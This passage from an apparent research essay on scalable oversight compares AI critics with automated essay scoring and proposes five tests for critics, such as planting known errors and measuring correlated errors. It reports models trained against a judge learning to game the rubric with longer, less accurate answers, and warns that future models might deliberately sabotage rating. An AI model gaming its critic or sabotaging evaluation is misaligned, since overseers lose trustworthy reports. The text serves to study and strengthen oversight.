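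Developers can control the pressure by stopping early, limiting the number of drafts, or penalising the model for moving far from its original behaviour. These measures help, though Kwa and colleagues prove that the usual penalty doesn't guarantee a gain in quality when errors are extreme enough. There is also little evidence from full-scale use. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* states that no one has documented a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

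### Other reasons to doubt the comparison

Students have their own aims and can reject a comment that would spoil the argument they want to make. The computer science students who used ChatGPT rejected nearly half of its feedback. AI oversight is harder in this respect because training reinforces whatever earns reward, so the model has no such protection from bad feedback. But students also want good marks and can set out to cheat, and a developer can test a model thousands of times and discard a version that went wrong.

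Jain and colleagues warn that future models might deliberately sabotage the rating process. Essay scoring can't show how people would cope with a critic that was trying to mislead them, because an essay scorer has no stake in the result. Elasky and colleagues didn't test dishonest critics either.

BABEL's nonsense fooled e-rater because older scorers couldn't understand the text they scored. Current critics can, which makes oversight easier and weakens any inference from the older studies. This ability protects them against crude tricks, but it doesn't supply criteria that a rubric leaves out. Mahmoud's stronger judge understood the answers and agreed with the three checkers on about 92% of rubric items, yet the model trained against it still learned to write longer and less accurate answers.

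Code and proofs can also be checked, while essays have no answer key. This is the best reason to expect AI oversight of such work to go better than essay marking. But an answer key can be wrong. Mahmud found that six of the original 120 "buggy" modules were correct and failed only because of quirks in the simulation. Those six made up half of the bugs the models had apparently missed.

A larger limitation is that people most need critics for work that has no test. In this respect, a research proposal is more like an essay than a program. Elasky and colleagues tested critics on code and logic puzzles, and they call it a hypothesis that their result carries over to work that is harder to check.

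Finally, critics are improving quickly. GPT-4 was harder to game than GPT-3.5 in Pan's experiment, and the stronger judge in Mahmoud's roughly halved the loss of overall quality. In the selection model, halving the standard deviation of the critic's error raises the quality of the highest-scoring of 1,000 drafts from 2.29 to 2.90 and cuts the overstatement from 2.29 to 0.72.

The models that critics oversee are also improving, and the errors of strong models are becoming more alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were most correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Goel and colleagues tested whether strong models err alike only because the questions they still miss are the hardest ones, and found that difficulty explained little of the similarity.

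Even so, if critics make fewer errors, they can miss fewer faults together even when their errors become more similar. Suppose two critics each go from missing 20% of faults to missing 5%, while the correlation between their errors doubles from 0.3 to 0.6. By the formula from Gorbett and colleagues, the share of faults that both miss falls from 8.8% to 3.1%. The second critic becomes less useful, though, because it now misses 62% of the faults that the first one misses, up from 44%.

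### Five tests for a critic

#### Judge gains with an independent measure

A developer should measure improvement with something other than the critic that gave the reward. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a stronger judge from another model family marked the trained model's answers every 20 steps. Harshness alone would lower that judge's scores throughout, but it couldn't make them fall while the training judge's scores rose. In Mahmoud and colleagues' run with the weak judge, results on a separate medical test peaked at step 200, and by step 450 the model had lost a quarter of its gain, though nothing in the training score showed when to stop.

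Using stronger judges or people costs money at every check. Mahmoud and colleagues also tried a cheaper signal that needs no judge. They showed the model the rubric, collected its answers, and measured how much less likely it would have been to write them without the rubric. In all four runs, this signal peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the three checkers' scores.

Both methods can show that the model has stopped improving by the rubric's standard, but not that the rubric is right. An AI judge may also make the same mistakes as the critic, and a measure stops being independent if developers repeatedly use it to choose which version to keep.

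#### Calibrate on local human judgements

Corsi and colleagues found that the best model and prompt for marking differed between universities, so a critic's published accuracy is a poor guide to its accuracy on a new task. To measure that accuracy, people need to judge a sample of the actual work. If they agree with the critic on 80% of 100 judgements, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way, so 100 judgements are enough for a rough check but too few to choose between two similar critics.

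Developers should not rely on correlation alone when they check an AI judge against human raters. In *EuroExec*, the judge's scores correlated better with the human raters' scores than the raters' scores did with one another, partly because the judge exaggerated the differences between models. Developers should also compare the spread of the scores, and report missed faults separately from false alarms.

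Calibration covers only the kind of work that people judged. A critic can agree with people on ordinary outputs and still have a rare flaw that training will exploit, so the developer has to repeat the calibration on outputs from the trained model. Where experts disagree, as they did about research proposals, more judgements won't produce a clear standard.

#### Plant known errors

A developer can plant errors and count how many a critic misses, as OpenAI did with CriticGPT and *Tampered ML* did with research proposals. Experts have to spend time creating errors that matter and checking that they are real.

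Tests with planted errors tend to overstate how well a critic catches real ones. On 42 designs for which Mahmud had both real and artificial bugs, models missed 28 of 504 real bugs and 9 of 504 artificial ones. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) reports a larger gap for database queries. Checks by an AI judge held back 70% to 90% of answers with planted errors, while the full system held back 43.7% of the wrong answers that the model had produced itself. Part of that gap is an artefact, because the system had already held back at least a third of the answers in the planted-error group before the errors were added.

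Results also depend on which errors are tested. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test with 100 errors planted in 10 research papers. AI reviewers struggled most with errors of omission, and seven of the errors were not found by any system. Nobody knows how closely planted errors match those that researchers make.

These tests also contain far more faults than ordinary work does. *MedPhysBench* (2026) raises this problem about medical calculations. Suppose a critic flags 90% of faulty work and 5% of sound work. If half the items are faulty, 95% of its flags are correct, but if only one item in 100 is faulty, 15% of them are correct.

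#### Measure whether critics err together

Before adding a second critic, a developer can give both critics the same set of checked work and count the faults that both miss. The second critic helps much less if the two tend to make the same errors. In the selection model with 1,000 drafts, averaging the scores of two critics with independent errors raises quality from 2.29 to 2.65. If their errors correlate at 0.75, about as closely as those of the AI markers in Corsi and colleagues' study, quality rises only to 2.37.

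The drawback is having to collect enough work with known faults. Gorbett and colleagues partly avoid this by giving two models the same pair of opposite claims, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that it is greater. If both models accept both claims, they share an error, which can be detected without knowing which claim is true.

This check gives a minimum for the number of shared errors, and the true number can be much higher. If two models both accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers are consistent, so the check misses their shared error. It also can't be used on many faults, such as a weak experimental design, because they have no clear opposite to test.

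#### Record the overseer's view first

Overseers who write down a judgement before reading an AI critique can later check what the critique changed. Without that record, disagreement between them could be lost unnoticed. In a small test in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people read the same AI critique of a paper and then rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. Its original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The test covered one paper and the raters were different people, so the difference could be chance, but it could also arise if reading the same critique suppressed real disagreement.

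The record should allow for uncertainty. In one experiment from *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people declined to answer 35% of the time without AI advice and 1% of the time with it. Paying them for accuracy raised the rate with AI advice to only 7%.

As with essay marking, judging the work before seeing the AI's judgment takes up much of the time the AI saves, and it doesn't stop people from being swayed. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists who had already recorded an estimate still moved about halfway towards the AI's, and they relied on it more under time pressure. Moving halfway can be sensible if the AI is good. Comparing an overseer's first and final estimates shows how far they moved, but checking whether the move was an improvement requires a known answer.
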